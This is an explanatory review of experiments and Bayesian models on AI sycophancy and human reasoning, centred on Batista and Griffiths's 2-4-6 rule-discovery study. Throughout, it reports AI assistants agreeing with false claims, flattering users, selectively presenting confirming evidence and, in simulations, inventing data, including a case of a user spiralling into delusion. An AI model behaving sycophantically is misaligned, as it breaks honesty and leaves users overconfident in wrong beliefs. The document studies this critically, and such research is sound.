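# Does a sycophantic AI assistant impair human reasoning? The evidence from randomised experiments

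## Sycophancy, reasoning tasks and how impairment is measured

AI assistants such as ChatGPT tend to agree with their users. Researchers call this sycophancy when the evidence does not warrant the agreement. Since 2025, several teams of psychologists, economists and computer scientists have run randomised experiments on how sycophancy affects human reasoning. The worry is that people who try out an idea on a sycophantic assistant become more confident in it without getting closer to the truth.

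Two studies reached results that seem to conflict but can both be true, because they used different comparison groups. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) found that people using an ordinary chatbot discovered a hidden rule about a fifth as often as people who saw evidence unrelated to their own guesses. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) found that people who consulted a measurably sycophantic chatbot did slightly better on questions with a known solution than people who had no chatbot.

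Experimenters give people a task with a known solution and randomly assign which assistant each person uses. They randomise because people ordinarily choose when to consult a chatbot. Someone who asks one about a tax question may know less about tax than someone who doesn't, or have more at stake, so the chatbot may not be the cause of any difference in how well they do. The task needs a known solution so that experimenters can tell whether people got it right, which they can't do for most of what people ask chatbots, such as whether to quit a job.

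### The parts of sycophancy

Sycophancy here means an assistant's tendency to agree with, support or flatter the user where the evidence does not warrant it. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) uses a sum to distinguish warranted from unwarranted agreement. A user writes that 18 − 12 = 5 and asks what the model thinks. If the model answers 5, although it answers 6 when asked the question alone, that is sycophantic agreement. If the user had claimed 6 and the model agreed, that would be genuine agreement. A reply that calls the user brilliant also contains sycophantic praise, whichever answer it gives. By adding a vector to a model's internal activations, Vennemeyer and colleagues could make it agree with more false claims while barely changing how often it praised the user. They could also increase the praise without increasing the agreement.

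In practice, praise and agreement overlap a little. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) reports that language models direct most of their excessive praise at what users have produced, and telling people that their hypothesis is brilliant comes close to telling them that it is right.

An assistant can also be sycophantic in its choice of what evidence to show, which probably matters more for reasoning. Suppose a user suspects that a medicine causes headaches. The assistant describes four patients who took it and had headaches, and leaves out the many who had none. Every sentence is true, and the assistant never says that it agrees. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, reviewed 70 papers and found that 44 dealt with open agreement with a checkable error. Only 16 covered quieter ways of favouring a user's opinion, such as framing, selective evidence and the omission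 of alternatives. They also surveyed 106 experts, of whom 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems, though the experts disagreed a good deal about which behaviours count. The choice of definition can reverse a result. Google's Gemini ranked as the most sycophantic model tested on a benchmark that counts how often models give way to a user's rebuttals, but as the least sycophantic on one that measures validation and uncritical acceptance of the user's framing in personal advice.

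The parts of sycophancy also seem to affect people differently. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, found that the one-sided presentation of facts drove the rise in certainty and extremity, whereas validation drove how much participants enjoyed the conversation. An experiment that increases validation without changing which facts are presented might therefore find little effect on certainty or extremity.

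The three studies varied different things. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) changed only whether a chatbot went along with users' mistakes, and left out flattery. Batista and Griffiths had one chatbot supply examples that fitted the user's guess and instructed another to make users feel intelligent and correct. Conlon and Schwardmann let their chatbots do all of these things at once, then measured supporting arguments, agreement and flattery separately in the transcripts.

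### Wason's 2-4-6 task

The task behind the central experiment comes from Wason (1960), *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*. Wason told 29 psychology undergraduates that the numbers 2, 4, 6 conformed to a simple rule he had in mind, and asked them to discover it. They wrote down their own triples, with a reason for each, and after each one Wason told them whether it fitted the rule. They were to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident, and if it was wrong they carried on. The rule was three numbers in increasing order.

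One 19-year-old student began with 8 10 12, 14 16 18, 20 22 24 and 1 3 5, all of which fitted the rule. She announced that the rule was to start with any number and add two each time, and Wason told her that this was wrong. She tried 2 6 10 and 1 50 99, which also fitted, and announced that the middle number was the average of the other two. This was wrong too. After trying 3 10 17 and 0 3 6, she proposed that the gaps between neighbouring numbers were equal, which is nearly the same as the rule Wason had just rejected. She then tried 12 8 4, which did not fit, and proposed a narrower version of the equal-gaps rule. Finally she tried 1 4 9, which has unequal gaps, and got the answer after 17 minutes.

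Another student found the rule in nine minutes, on her first announcement. She too started with even numbers at regular intervals, but then tried 6 4 2, 2 6 8, 8 54 98 and 1 17 23 before announcing it.

Six of the 29 students were right at their first announcement, 22 were wrong, and one never announced anything. The six had tried an average of eight triples before their first announcement, while the 22 had tried fewer than four. For every triple compatible with the reasons they had given so far, the successful students tried an average of 1.79 that were incompatible, compared with 0.24 for the others.

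In *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, Klayman and Ha (1987) introduced the term "positive test strategy" for the common approach of testing a hypothesis by looking at cases that should fit it. They thought the strategy could be sensible, but whether it works depends on how the hypothesis relates to the truth, which the person testing it usually cannot know.

In Wason's task, the hypothesis is narrower than the true rule, which is any increasing triple. Every triple that increases by two fits both, so a student who believes the rule is "increasing by two" and tests only such triples will always hear "yes". She needs to test a triple that breaks her hypothesis but fits the true rule, like 2 4 7. A "no" doesn't help her much, because any triple that breaks the true rule, like 6 4 2, also breaks her hypothesis and gives her no reason to drop it.

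Positive testing would work with some other rules. If the rule were "three even numbers", someone who believed it was "increasing by two" could test 1 3 5, be told "no", and know at once that she was wrong. If the rule were narrower than her hypothesis, such as "consecutive even numbers", only positive tests could expose the error.

Klayman and Ha also show that a positive test is often more likely than a negative test to reveal a mistake in a hypothesis. Suppose the true rule and the hypothesis each cover about the same fraction *p* of all cases. The hypothesis then wrongly includes about as many cases as it wrongly leaves out. But the wrongly included cases are among the fraction *p* that the hypothesis covers, while the wrongly omitted ones are spread through the remaining 1 − *p*. A positive test is therefore about (1 − *p*)/*p* times as likely as a negative test to find a mistake. About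 a sixth of all triples are increasing, so for Wason's rule it would be about five times as likely. Wason's students went wrong because their hypotheses covered far fewer triples than the true rule, which broke the assumption of equal size.

A person whose hypothesis is too narrow needs to see a case that falls outside it, which another person or an assistant could supply. But if the assistant offers only examples that fit what the user already thinks, it repeats the user's own mistake, and the user may take the examples for independent evidence. Batista and Griffiths adapted the task to test this, with a chatbot supplying the triples.

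Most of Wason's students got the rule wrong at first, without using an AI assistant. A low discovery rate (the share of participants whose final hypothesis is the true rule) among people using a chatbot is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the chatbot impaired their reasoning.

### How the experiments create their conditions

Under random assignment, chance decides which assistant each participant gets, so the groups do not differ systematically in ability or prior opinion. Experimenters usually create the different assistants by changing the system prompt, the hidden instructions that set a chatbot's behaviour. Conlon and Schwardmann gave their two chatbots the same instructions, except that one prompt also encouraged the chatbot to help participants feel confident in the way they were leaning.

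In a between-person design, such as Batista and Griffiths's, each participant experiences only one condition. In a within-person design, each participant experiences several, as when Bo and colleagues had 24 students each use both of their chatbots. Comparing people with themselves removes much of the noise from differences in skill, but what they learn in one condition may carry over into the next. Many of these teams also preregistered their studies, filing their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting data, which makes it harder to search for a favourable result afterwards.

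### Worse than what?

Whether a sycophantic assistant impairs reasoning depends heavily on what it is compared with. In an invented example, four groups of 100 people attempt the same puzzle. With no assistant, 40 solve it. With a sycophantic assistant, instructed to support whatever the user thinks, 50 solve it. With a default assistant, which has no instruction to be more or less agreeable than usual, 52 solve it. With an unbiased assistant, which gives evidence that does not depend on what the user believes, 75 solve it.

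Whether the sycophantic assistant impairs reasoning depends on the comparison. The group using it gives 25 fewer correct answers than the group using the unbiased assistant, but ten more than the group working alone. The default assistant is about as bad as the sycophantic one, though people do better with either than alone. If 65 people solved the puzzle unaided and the other numbers stayed the same, both the sycophantic and the default assistant would do harm on either comparison. A team without a no-chat control, meaning a group that does the same task without any assistant, would collect the same data in both cases and so could not tell them apart.

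A default assistant may not be a neutral baseline. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) found that, on one benchmark of opinions, a model with no special instructions agreed with the user's stated view 71.7% of the time, against 54.8% when the prompt told it to judge claims on their merits. If an experiment finds no difference between default and sycophantic assistants, the reason may be that the default one is already sycophantic.

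An assistant that always pushes back is also biased, since its replies still depend on what the user believes. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested neutral and challenging assistants separately for roughly this reason, since affirmation and challenge may each have their own effects. They mostly measured outcomes about relationships and advice-seeking rather than reasoning, but their three-week study had the widest range of comparison groups apart from Batista and Griffiths's.

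| Experiment | No assistant | Default | Sycophantic | Unbiased or neutral | Correcting or challenging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batista and Griffiths | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Bo and colleagues | no | no | yes | no | yes |
| Ibrahim and colleagues, three-week study | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Naveed and Fain | no | yes | yes | yes | no |

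None of the five studies includes every comparison group, so Batista and Griffiths cannot say whether their participants would have done better alone, and Conlon and Schwardmann cannot say how much better theirs would have done with an unbiased adviser.

### Confidence and calibration

Accuracy is the share of people who end up with the right answer. Most of these experiments also ask participants to rate their confidence, usually from 0 to 100, that their answer is right. Calibration is how closely those confidence ratings match accuracy. Someone who rates ten answers at 70 each and gets seven right is well calibrated.

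Judging assistants by users' confidence alone can favour the one that leaves more people with the wrong answer. Suppose 100 people finish a puzzle with one assistant. Their average confidence is 80 out of 100, but only ten of them are right, so as a group they are overconfident by 70 points. Another 100 people use a different assistant and finish with an average confidence of 40. Thirty of them are right, so this group is overconfident by only ten points.

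Lower confidence can be an improvement even when accuracy doesn't change. If only ten people were right but the average confidence rating had dropped to 30, the gap between confidence and accuracy would be 20 points instead of 70, and people who doubt a wrong answer have a reason to keep looking. But confidence can also drop too far. A group with 60 right answers and an average rating of 30 is underconfident, and some of its members may abandon a correct answer. The average also doesn't show whether the people who doubt their answers are the ones who got them wrong.

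In Batista and Griffiths's study, the group that found the rule most often also lost the most confidence. Most of its members still had the rule wrong at the end, so their doubt was justified.

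## The Bayesian argument that agreement raises confidence without improving accuracy

Batista and Griffiths show that a perfectly rational person would grow surer of a wrong answer while chatting with an agreeable assistant if she made a single mistake, which is to think that the assistant's examples come from the world when they come from her own guess. This would happen even if she didn't want her guess to be right and didn't overlook evidence against it.

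Their argument rests on Bayes' rule, the standard rule for changing one's beliefs in the light of evidence. A person begins with a probability for each hypothesis, called the prior. She multiplies each prior by the likelihood, which is how probable the evidence would be if that hypothesis were true. Then she rescales the results so that they add up to one, and these are her new beliefs, called the posterior. For a hypothesis h and evidence d:

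p(h | d) = p(d | h) × p(h) / p(d)

The bar means "given". The denominator, p(d), is the sum of p(d | h) × p(h) over all the hypotheses. It is how probable the person thought the evidence was before she saw it.

### A worked example

Suppose a user plays a version of Wason's game with only the even numbers from 2 to 20. She has seen 2 4 6 and is considering three rules. "Three consecutive even numbers" allows eight triples, from 2 4 6 to 16 18 20, and she gives it a probability of 50%. "Increasing even numbers" allows 120 triples, and she gives it 30%. "Any three even numbers", in any order and with repeats, allows 1,000 triples, and she gives it 20%. The last rule is true, as it was in Batista and Griffiths's experiment.

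An assistant now shows her 8 10 12. She assumes that it picked this triple at random from all those that fit the true rule, so the likelihood under each rule is one divided by the number of triples the rule allows. Multiplying by the priors gives:

- consecutive: 0.5 × 1/8 = 0.0625
- increasing: 0.3 × 1/120 = 0.0025
- any three: 0.2 × 1/1,000 = 0.0002

The total is 0.0652, so the first rule's share rises from 50% to about 96%. All three rules allow 8 10 12, but an assistant choosing at random from a thousand triples would be unlikely to pick one of the eight consecutive ones.

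If the assistant had shown her 14 4 10 instead, the first two rules would have had a likelihood of zero, and she would have been certain of the third.

| Rule | Triples allowed | Prior | After 8 10 12 | After 4 10 14 | After 14 4 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three consecutive even numbers | 8 | 50% | 95.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Increasing even numbers | 120 | 30% | 3.8% | 92.6% | 0% |
| Any three even numbers (true) | 1,000 | 20% | 0.3% | 7.4% | 100% |

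Psychologists call her assumption about the assistant strong sampling. *The diversity effect in inductive reasoning depends on sampling assumptions* illustrates how powerful this assumption can be. A teacher picks two animals at random from a list of those that produce a certain substance, and gets a dog and a wolf. That pair is nearly 20,000 times as probable from a list of 36 canines as from a list of 5,000 mammals.

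Without strong sampling, the user's confidence would not have risen. Suppose she had thought of 8 10 12 herself and been told that it fitted the rule, as Wason's students did. All three rules predict that answer, so a Bayesian would have kept their probabilities at 50%, 30% and 20%. An assistant that supplies confirming examples can therefore mislead a rational person in a way that her own confirming tests could not.

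### When the examples come from the truth

Batista and Griffiths first consider an unbiased assistant, which draws each example from the true process. After n examples, the user's belief in a hypothesis is proportional to her prior times all the likelihoods:

p(h | d₁, …, dₙ) ∝ p(h) × p(d₁ | h) × … × p(dₙ | h)

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log p(h) + log p(d₁ | h) + … + log p(dₙ | h)

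The first term, the prior, stays the same size while the rest of the sum grows, so it matters less and less. Because the examples come from the true process, the rest approaches n times the average of log p(d | h) over the examples that process produces. The negative of this average is the cross-entropy between the truth and the hypothesis, which measures how badly the hypothesis predicts what happens. As examples accumulate, the hypothesis with the lowest cross-entropy increases its lead over the others. If one of the hypotheses matches the truth, it has the lowest cross-entropy, and its posterior goes to one.

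In the worked example this happens very fast. Of the 1,000 triples of even numbers, 880 are not in increasing order, and any one of those rules out both wrong hypotheses. An unbiased assistant would therefore rule out both with its first example 88% of the time, and within three examples 99.8% of the time.

### When the examples come from the guess

A sycophantic assistant asks for the user's guess, g, and draws an example that fits it. The user doesn't know the example was chosen this way and updates exactly as before. Batista and Griffiths calculate what the user will believe on average, assuming that people state each hypothesis with a probability equal to their belief in it. In the worked example, 50% of a large group of users would state the first rule, 30% the second and 20% the third.

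To find the average posterior of some hypothesis h, take every possible combination of a guess and an example, and weight the resulting posterior by how often that combination comes up. Writing Σ for a sum over the items in brackets:

average posterior of h = Σ(g, d) p(g) × p(d | g) × [p(d | h) × p(h) / p(d)]

The part in square brackets is Bayes' rule and doesn't involve the guess, so the guesses can be added up separately:

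= Σ(d) [p(d | h) × p(h) / p(d)] × Σ(g) p(d | g) × p(g)

The second sum runs over every hypothesis the user might state, multiplying its probability by the likelihood of the example. That is the definition of p(d), so it cancels with the p(d) in the denominator:

= Σ(d) p(d | h) × p(h) = p(h)

The last step holds because the probabilities of all possible examples under h add up to one, so the average posterior equals the prior. The true rule does not appear in the calculation, so the conversation cannot bring people closer to it on average.

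In the worked example, the average probability that users give the true rule is 20% both before and after they see a triple. Users who state "consecutive" always see a consecutive triple and end up giving the true rule a probability of 0.3%. Users who state "increasing" usually see a triple like 4 10 14, occasionally one like 8 10 12, and end up at 6.9% on average. Users who state "any three" see a triple that isn't increasing 88% of the time and end up at 88.8% on average. Weighting these by 50%, 30% and 20% gives 0.15 + 2.1 + 17.8, which is 20% after rounding.

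Each user's belief in the true rule moves away from 20%, though. A user who states "consecutive" is 96% sure of it after one example and 99.7% sure after two. In the long run nearly everyone becomes certain of some rule. Since belief in the true rule still averages 20%, about a fifth of users must end up certain of the true rule and the rest certain of a wrong one.

As a result, users' overconfidence grows from 18 to about 80 percentage points. At the start, their average confidence in the rule they state is 38% (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²), and 20% of them are right. At the end, they are about 100% confident, and still only 20% of them are right.

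The derivation has a forerunner in research on how languages and ideas change as people pass them on. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) recounts a 2007 proof by Griffiths and Kalish that when each Bayesian learner sees only data produced by the previous one, the distribution of hypotheses along the chain converges to the learners' prior. In an experiment the same year, people who learned a mathematical relationship from one another's answers arrived at a rising straight line within four generations, whatever the first person had seen. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) notes that the proof assumes all the learners share the same prior and likelihoods. The user of a sycophantic assistant becomes certain because she remembers all the earlier examples, whereas each learner in such a chain starts afresh, so the hypothesis keeps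 changing from one learner to the next.

The result that accuracy stays exactly the same depends on people stating hypotheses in proportion to their beliefs. If everyone stated the hypothesis they thought most likely, a sycophantic assistant would amplify whatever most people already thought. In the worked example, they would all state "consecutive", and their average belief in the true rule would fall from 20% to 0.3% after one example. If the hypothesis they favoured happened to be true, they would all end up right.

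The derivation also predicts that people with a sycophantic assistant will do worse than people with an unbiased one. It does not predict that they will find the truth less often than people with no assistant, because on average their beliefs do not change, but it does predict that they will be much more overconfident. The derivation applies to default assistants only if they also choose examples to fit the user's guess, which Batista and Griffiths had to test by experiment.

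### Simulated conversations that spiral

Real conversations rarely consist of examples of a rule, and assistants are sycophantic only some of the time. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) built a model that allows for both. They wanted to explain cases like that of Eugene Torres, an accountant who came to believe, within weeks of talking to a chatbot, that he was trapped in a false universe.

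In their model, a user wonders which of two claims is true, for example whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. Each round of conversation has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion, choosing each claim as often as she believes it.
2. The bot privately collects two pieces of data, such as two of the day's headlines. Each one points towards the truth with probability 3/5 and away from it with probability 2/5.
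3. The bot reports one piece of data. With probability π it is sycophantic and reports whatever most supports the opinion she has just stated, inventing it if necessary. Otherwise it picks one of the two at random and reports it truthfully.
4. The user updates by Bayes' rule, believing that the bot always picks at random and tells the truth.

The bot validates whichever claim she last favoured. Each reply makes her a little more likely to state the same opinion again, which the bot then validates again. A single reply multiplies her odds by 1.5 in favour of the claim it supports, so if she starts undecided, 12 more misleading replies than accurate ones are enough to make her 99% sure of the false claim.

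Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations for each value of π and counted how often this happened within 100 rounds. It almost never happened with an unbiased bot. It was significantly more common even when the bot was sycophantic in only a tenth of its replies, and when the bot was always sycophantic it happened in half of the conversations. This matches Batista and Griffiths's derivation. The users started out giving the truth a 50% chance, the bot's replies did not depend on the truth, and half of the users ended up certain of the truth and half certain of the falsehood.

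Chandra and colleagues picked these settings somewhat arbitrarily, though they report that changing the user's prior or the 99% threshold changes the overall rates but not the pattern. Their comparison with a bot that invents claims at random, ignoring the user's opinion, is a better test of whether sycophancy causes the false certainty. That bot also led some users to false certainty, but significantly fewer at every value of π, because its errors did not follow the user's opinions and so did not build on one another.

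### A bot that can't lie, and a user who knows

Chandra and colleagues also simulated a sycophantic bot that could not invent data. It reported only true data, choosing whichever piece best supported the user's view. This reduced the number of users who became certain of the falsehood, but the number still rose with π, and the increase was again significant at π = 0.1 and above.

Suppose the user in the model states the false claim. A randomly chosen piece of data supports that claim 40% of the time. A bot that looks at two pieces and reports the more supportive one can support her whenever at least one of them favours her claim, which is 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²). So most of what she hears supports the false claim, even though most of the data support the true one.

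Another remedy is to warn the user. Chandra and colleagues simulated a user who knew exactly how a sycophantic bot behaves but not how often this one was sycophantic (π). She initially considered every value of π from zero to one equally likely, then learned about π and the claim together. These users became certain of the falsehood much less often. When the bot was extremely sycophantic, they noticed, stopped trusting it and stayed near 50% confidence in the claim. Their risk was significantly higher than with an unbiased bot only when π was from 0.1 to 0.5, where the bot was informative enough to be worth listening to.

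Combining the two remedies did not eliminate the risk, which stayed significantly above the baseline for every π from 0.2 upwards. Among informed users, a sycophantic bot that told only truths did more damage than one that could lie. Chandra and colleagues suggest that selected truths are harder for users to detect than inventions because they leave fainter statistical traces.

The paper's title somewhat overstates the danger to informed users. Someone who correctly understands how her evidence is produced is calibrated, so when she reaches 99% confidence she is wrong at most 1% of the time. Starting from even odds, she can therefore become 99% sure of a falsehood in at most one conversation in 99, averaged over the values of π that she considers possible. The users who became certain of the falsehood in half of their conversations were also ideal Bayesians, but they had a false belief about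 the bot. Chandra and colleagues reply that even very small increases matter when a billion people use chatbots. That is fair, but it is a different concern from the claim that any rational person who chats for long enough will probably be deluded.

### Users who correct for flattery

Conlon and Schwardmann reach nearly the opposite conclusion using a model in which users know roughly how sycophantic their assistant is. Two people with opposite initial leanings each choose a number, aiming to get as close as possible to an unknown best answer. The AI has its own imperfect estimate of that answer. It balances agreeing with the user against reporting its estimate accurately, and the best compromise is to shift the estimate by a fixed amount, β, in the direction the user is leaning. Users know only the average of β. They subtract this average from what the AI reports, then give the result a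 weight w when combining it with their own prior.

Suppose two people are deciding how much of $100 to put into a fund. One is inclined to invest $70 and the other $30. The AI estimates that the best amount is $60, but it shifts its advice by $20 in the direction each person leans, so it recommends $80 to the first and $40 to the second. Both expect this shift, so both work out that the AI's estimate is $60. If they give this estimate the same weight as their own view, they invest $65 and $45. The gap between them has halved, from $40 to $20, even though both received flattering advice.

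In general, the advice changes the gap by

w × [2 × (β − expected β) − original gap]

When β is what users expect, the first term disappears and the gap always shrinks. Conlon and Schwardmann call this convergence. When the AI is more sycophantic than users expect, the gap shrinks by less. If the AI shifted its advice by $30 while the two investors still expected $20, they would end up at $70 and $40. Two investors who expected no shift would take the advice of $80 and $40 at face value and invest $75 and $35, leaving the gap at $40. If the shift were $30 and they expected none, they would end up $50 apart. Sycophancy can therefore widen the gap in this model too, but only if the unexpected part of the shift is more than half of the original gap.

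Sycophancy still does harm when users correct for it properly on average. They can subtract the average shift but not the variation around it, so the more β varies, the noisier the advice and the less weight a rational user gives it. An assistant that always flattered by the same amount would do no harm to users who knew that amount.

Batista and Griffiths preregistered the predictions they drew from their derivation. Conlon and Schwardmann's model has less support in this respect, since they offer it as a possible explanation of why a sycophantic chatbot brought their participants closer together.

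### What users believe about how the assistant chose its evidence

The user follows Bayes' rule in all of these models, and their results differ mainly because they assume different things about what she believes. In Batista and Griffiths's derivation and Chandra and colleagues' main simulation, she wrongly thinks the assistant chose its evidence without regard to her opinion. In Conlon and Schwardmann's model, she knows that the assistant slants its advice toward her opinion, and roughly by how much.

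In the worked example, the false confidence disappears if we change only this belief, so that the user knows the assistant picks triples to fit her guess. When she says "consecutive" and it shows her 8 10 12, she realises that it would have been just as likely to do so whichever rule was true. The likelihoods are equal, so her probabilities for the three rules stay at 50%, 30% and 20%.

She doesn't learn anything either, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann's users do. Their AI adds its slant to a real estimate, which users can partly recover, while the sycophantic assistant's answers in the derivation don't depend on the truth. Knowing about the sycophancy protects people from false confidence, but they only benefit from the advice if it contains information they can recover.

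Some people seem to correct for selected evidence, but many seem not to. In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) studied situations in which a source is more likely to pass on information that resembles what its audience already believes. Some participants had to draw conclusions from the signals missing from their screens, while a control group had the same information with every signal displayed. A substantial fraction of participants ignored what they couldn't see. In an earlier draft of the paper, Enke (2017) reported that some people corrected for the selection fully, while many stated exactly the beliefs that complete neglect of it would produce. Such a population would include both the user Batista and Griffiths describe and the one Conlon and Schwardmann describe.

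People might learn from experience to correct for an assistant's slant, as Conlon and Schwardmann suggest regular users of ChatGPT have done. But they can learn this only if they sometimes find out the truth from another source. A person who instead judges an assistant by how often it agrees with her will come to trust a sycophantic one more. Gentzkow and colleagues proved in 2025 that people who judge sources by agreement with their own reasoning end up overtrusting like-minded ones, even if that reasoning is only slightly biased. Suspecting an assistant of sycophancy may not be enough either. Chandra and colleagues note that Torres came to suspect his chatbot of it and kept spiralling anyway.

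People may also rarely check the answers that would reveal sycophancy. In *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, Cheng and Reshidi (2026) model a company that wants its AI to look as reliable on every topic as it is on the ones it advertises. If users check all answers equally often, the company does best by having the AI exaggerate, because bold answers seem to come from a well-informed source. If users check surprising answers sufficiently more often than expected ones, the company does best by making the AI sycophantic, moving some answers towards what users already believe, because users are less likely to check those answers.

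The two main experiments probably also encouraged different beliefs about the assistant. Batista and Griffiths told participants that they would work with an AI agent to discover a rule, so participants had good reason to treat its triples as fair samples of that rule. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants told a ChatGPT-like assistant which way they were leaning and then asked it for advice, and most of them already used AI tools every week.

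## The rule-discovery experiment with confirming, default and unbiased assistants

Batista and Griffiths tested their argument on 557 people paid to take part through the website Prolific, and published the results in February 2026. Participants tried to discover a hidden rule about sets of three numbers with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Chat. In each of three rounds, they guessed the rule and rated how likely their guess was to be right, and the assistant gave them one set of numbers.

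The rule was that all three numbers are even. Like Wason's rule, it is broader than the rule most people think of when they see 2 4 6. The main change from Wason's task was that the assistant supplied the triples, whereas Wason's students made up their own. This let Batista and Griffiths control the evidence, and it resembles asking a chatbot for information. It also meant that participants depended on the assistant for the surprising triples that Wason's more successful students had thought of themselves.

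### The five assistants

Each participant was randomly assigned one of five assistants. Suppose a participant has seen 2 4 6 and guesses "even numbers going up by two". This table uses invented triples to show what each assistant might give her next.

| Assistant | How it treats her guess | Possible next triple |
|---|---|---|
| Confirming | Chooses a triple that fits it | 8 10 12 |
| Disconfirming | Chooses a triple that breaks it | 2 4 8 |
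| Random sequence | Ignores it and draws even numbers at random | 38 6 72 |
| Agreeable | Makes her feel intelligent and correct | 10 12 14, with praise |
| Default | Has no instruction to agree or disagree | 20 22 24, or anything else |

The confirming assistant is sycophantic in its choice of evidence, and the agreeable assistant is sycophantic mainly in its manner. Only the random-sequence assistant is unbiased.

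The confirming assistant gives the participant accurate examples, such as 8 10 12, which fits the hidden rule. She reaches the wrong conclusion because she never sees a sequence like 38 6 72.

### How many people found the rule

People with the random-sequence assistant found the rule most often, and people with the default assistant found it least often.

| Assistant | Discovery rate | Found the rule |
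|---|---|---|
| Random sequence | 29.5% | 28 of 95 |
| Disconfirming | 14.1% | 14 of 99 |
| Agreeable | 11.8% | 12 of 102 |
| Confirming | 8.4% | 9 of 107 |
| Default | 5.9% | 6 of 101 |

The counts are an inference from the percentages. They also reproduce the total of 504 usable answers and the result of the overall test.

The five rates differed (p < .001), as Batista and Griffiths had predicted in their preregistration. They used permutation tests, which shuffle participants among the groups thousands of times and count how often chance alone produces differences as large as the real ones.

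The researchers also preregistered three comparisons between pairs of assistants, with less clear results. They expected people with the confirming assistant to find the rule less often than people with the disconfirming one. The rates were 8.4% and 14.1%, but a gap that large would turn up by chance about one time in seven, so the difference was not statistically significant (p = .143).

The confirming and default assistants did not differ significantly either (p = .686). People with the default assistant found the rule significantly less often than those with the disconfirming one (5.9% against 14.1%, p = .043), but the difference was only just significant. The preregistered test was one-sided, meaning it checked for a difference only in the predicted direction, and the ordinary 95% confidence interval for the gap includes zero. On the inferred counts, if one more person with the default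 assistant had found the rule, the p-value would have been about .08.

The study's best-remembered finding is that people found the rule about five times as often with the random-sequence assistant as with the default one. This comparison was exploratory, but it is by far the study's strongest accuracy result. A gap of 23.6 percentage points among about 200 people is very unlikely to be chance (p < .001), even allowing for the ten possible pairs of assistants. On the inferred counts, people with the confirming assistant also did clearly worse than those with the random-sequence one, as the derivation predicts. The size of the fivefold ratio is much less certain than the existence of a gap. Because only six people found the rule with the default assistant, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about two to about eleven.

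Random triples helped more than triples chosen to contradict the participant's guess (29.5% against 14.1%), and the difference is probably real, with a p-value of about .01 on the inferred counts. One likely reason is that a triple can contradict a guess but leave other wrong rules possible. If the guess is "even numbers going up by two", then 2 4 8 contradicts it, but "increasing even numbers" still fits everything so far. A participant who switches to that rule has only a round or two left to learn that it is also wrong. The triple 38 6 72 would have ruled out both rules.

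Even with random triples, about 70% of participants did not find the rule. The ideal Bayesian in the worked example above would almost always have found it within three examples, but she had only three rules to choose from, one of which was true. Real participants had to think of "any three even numbers" themselves, and someone looking at 38 6 72 may look for a formula before considering a rule that simple.

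### How confident they became

The differences in confidence were far larger, and here the preregistered predictions mostly held. Batista and Griffiths found that between rounds 1 and 3, people's confidence ratings rose by an average of 9.5 points with the confirming assistant and 5.4 with the default one. Ratings fell by an average of 20.6 points with the disconfirming assistant and 56.8 with the random-sequence one. The average change with the agreeable assistant was between +9.5 and −56.8 points. The type of assistant accounted for 36% of the variation in confidence changes.

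The confirming and disconfirming assistants differed by 30 points, and the default and disconfirming assistants by 26. Both differences were highly significant, and each was about one standard deviation, which psychologists consider large. In an exploratory comparison, the default and random-sequence assistants differed by 62 points, or nearly two standard deviations. The confirming and default assistants did not differ significantly (p = .159).

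Finding the rule could have made some people with the confirming assistant more confident, so Batista and Griffiths had planned to repeat the comparison among only those who failed to find it. In this group, confidence still rose by 10.5 points with the confirming assistant and fell by 15.8 points with the disconfirming assistant.

We can also infer limits on people's average confidence at the start and the end from these changes. Ratings ran from 0 to 100, so the random-sequence group, which lost 56.8 points on average, must have started at an average of about 57 or more, and the confirming group, which gained 9.5, must have started at about 90 or less. Random assignment makes it likely that the groups started at about the same level, so both probably started between about 57 and 90. Adding each group's change to this range gives its possible final confidence.

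| Assistant | Change in confidence | Possible final average | Discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirming | +9.5 | 66 to 100 | 8.4% |
| Default | +5.4 | 62 to 96 | 5.9% |
| Disconfirming | −20.6 | 36 to 70 | 14.1% |
| Random sequence | −56.8 | 0 to 34 | 29.5% |

People with the default assistant therefore ended with an average confidence of at least 62, although only about 6% of them were right, so they were overconfident by at least 56 points. People with the random-sequence assistant were at most about four points overconfident, and may have been underconfident. The default group's overconfidence was probably greater than 56 points, because that minimum assumes everyone in the random-sequence group finished with exactly zero confidence.

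Most of this overconfidence existed before the assistant could have had much effect. Of the 62-point gap between the default and random-sequence groups, about 57 points came from people losing confidence when they saw random triples, and only about five from people gaining confidence with the default assistant. The default assistant mainly left people as sure of a wrong answer as they already were, when better evidence would have made them less sure. That is still a harm if the better evidence was available, but it is different from making people more certain. People might also have gained the five points just by thinking about their guess for three rounds.

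The gains are also small compared with those the derivation predicts for an ideal Bayesian, who can go from 50% to 96% after one example. People who started at 80 or 90 had little room to rise. Some participants may also have suspected that the assistant was picking triples to match their guess, in which case they were right not to update much.

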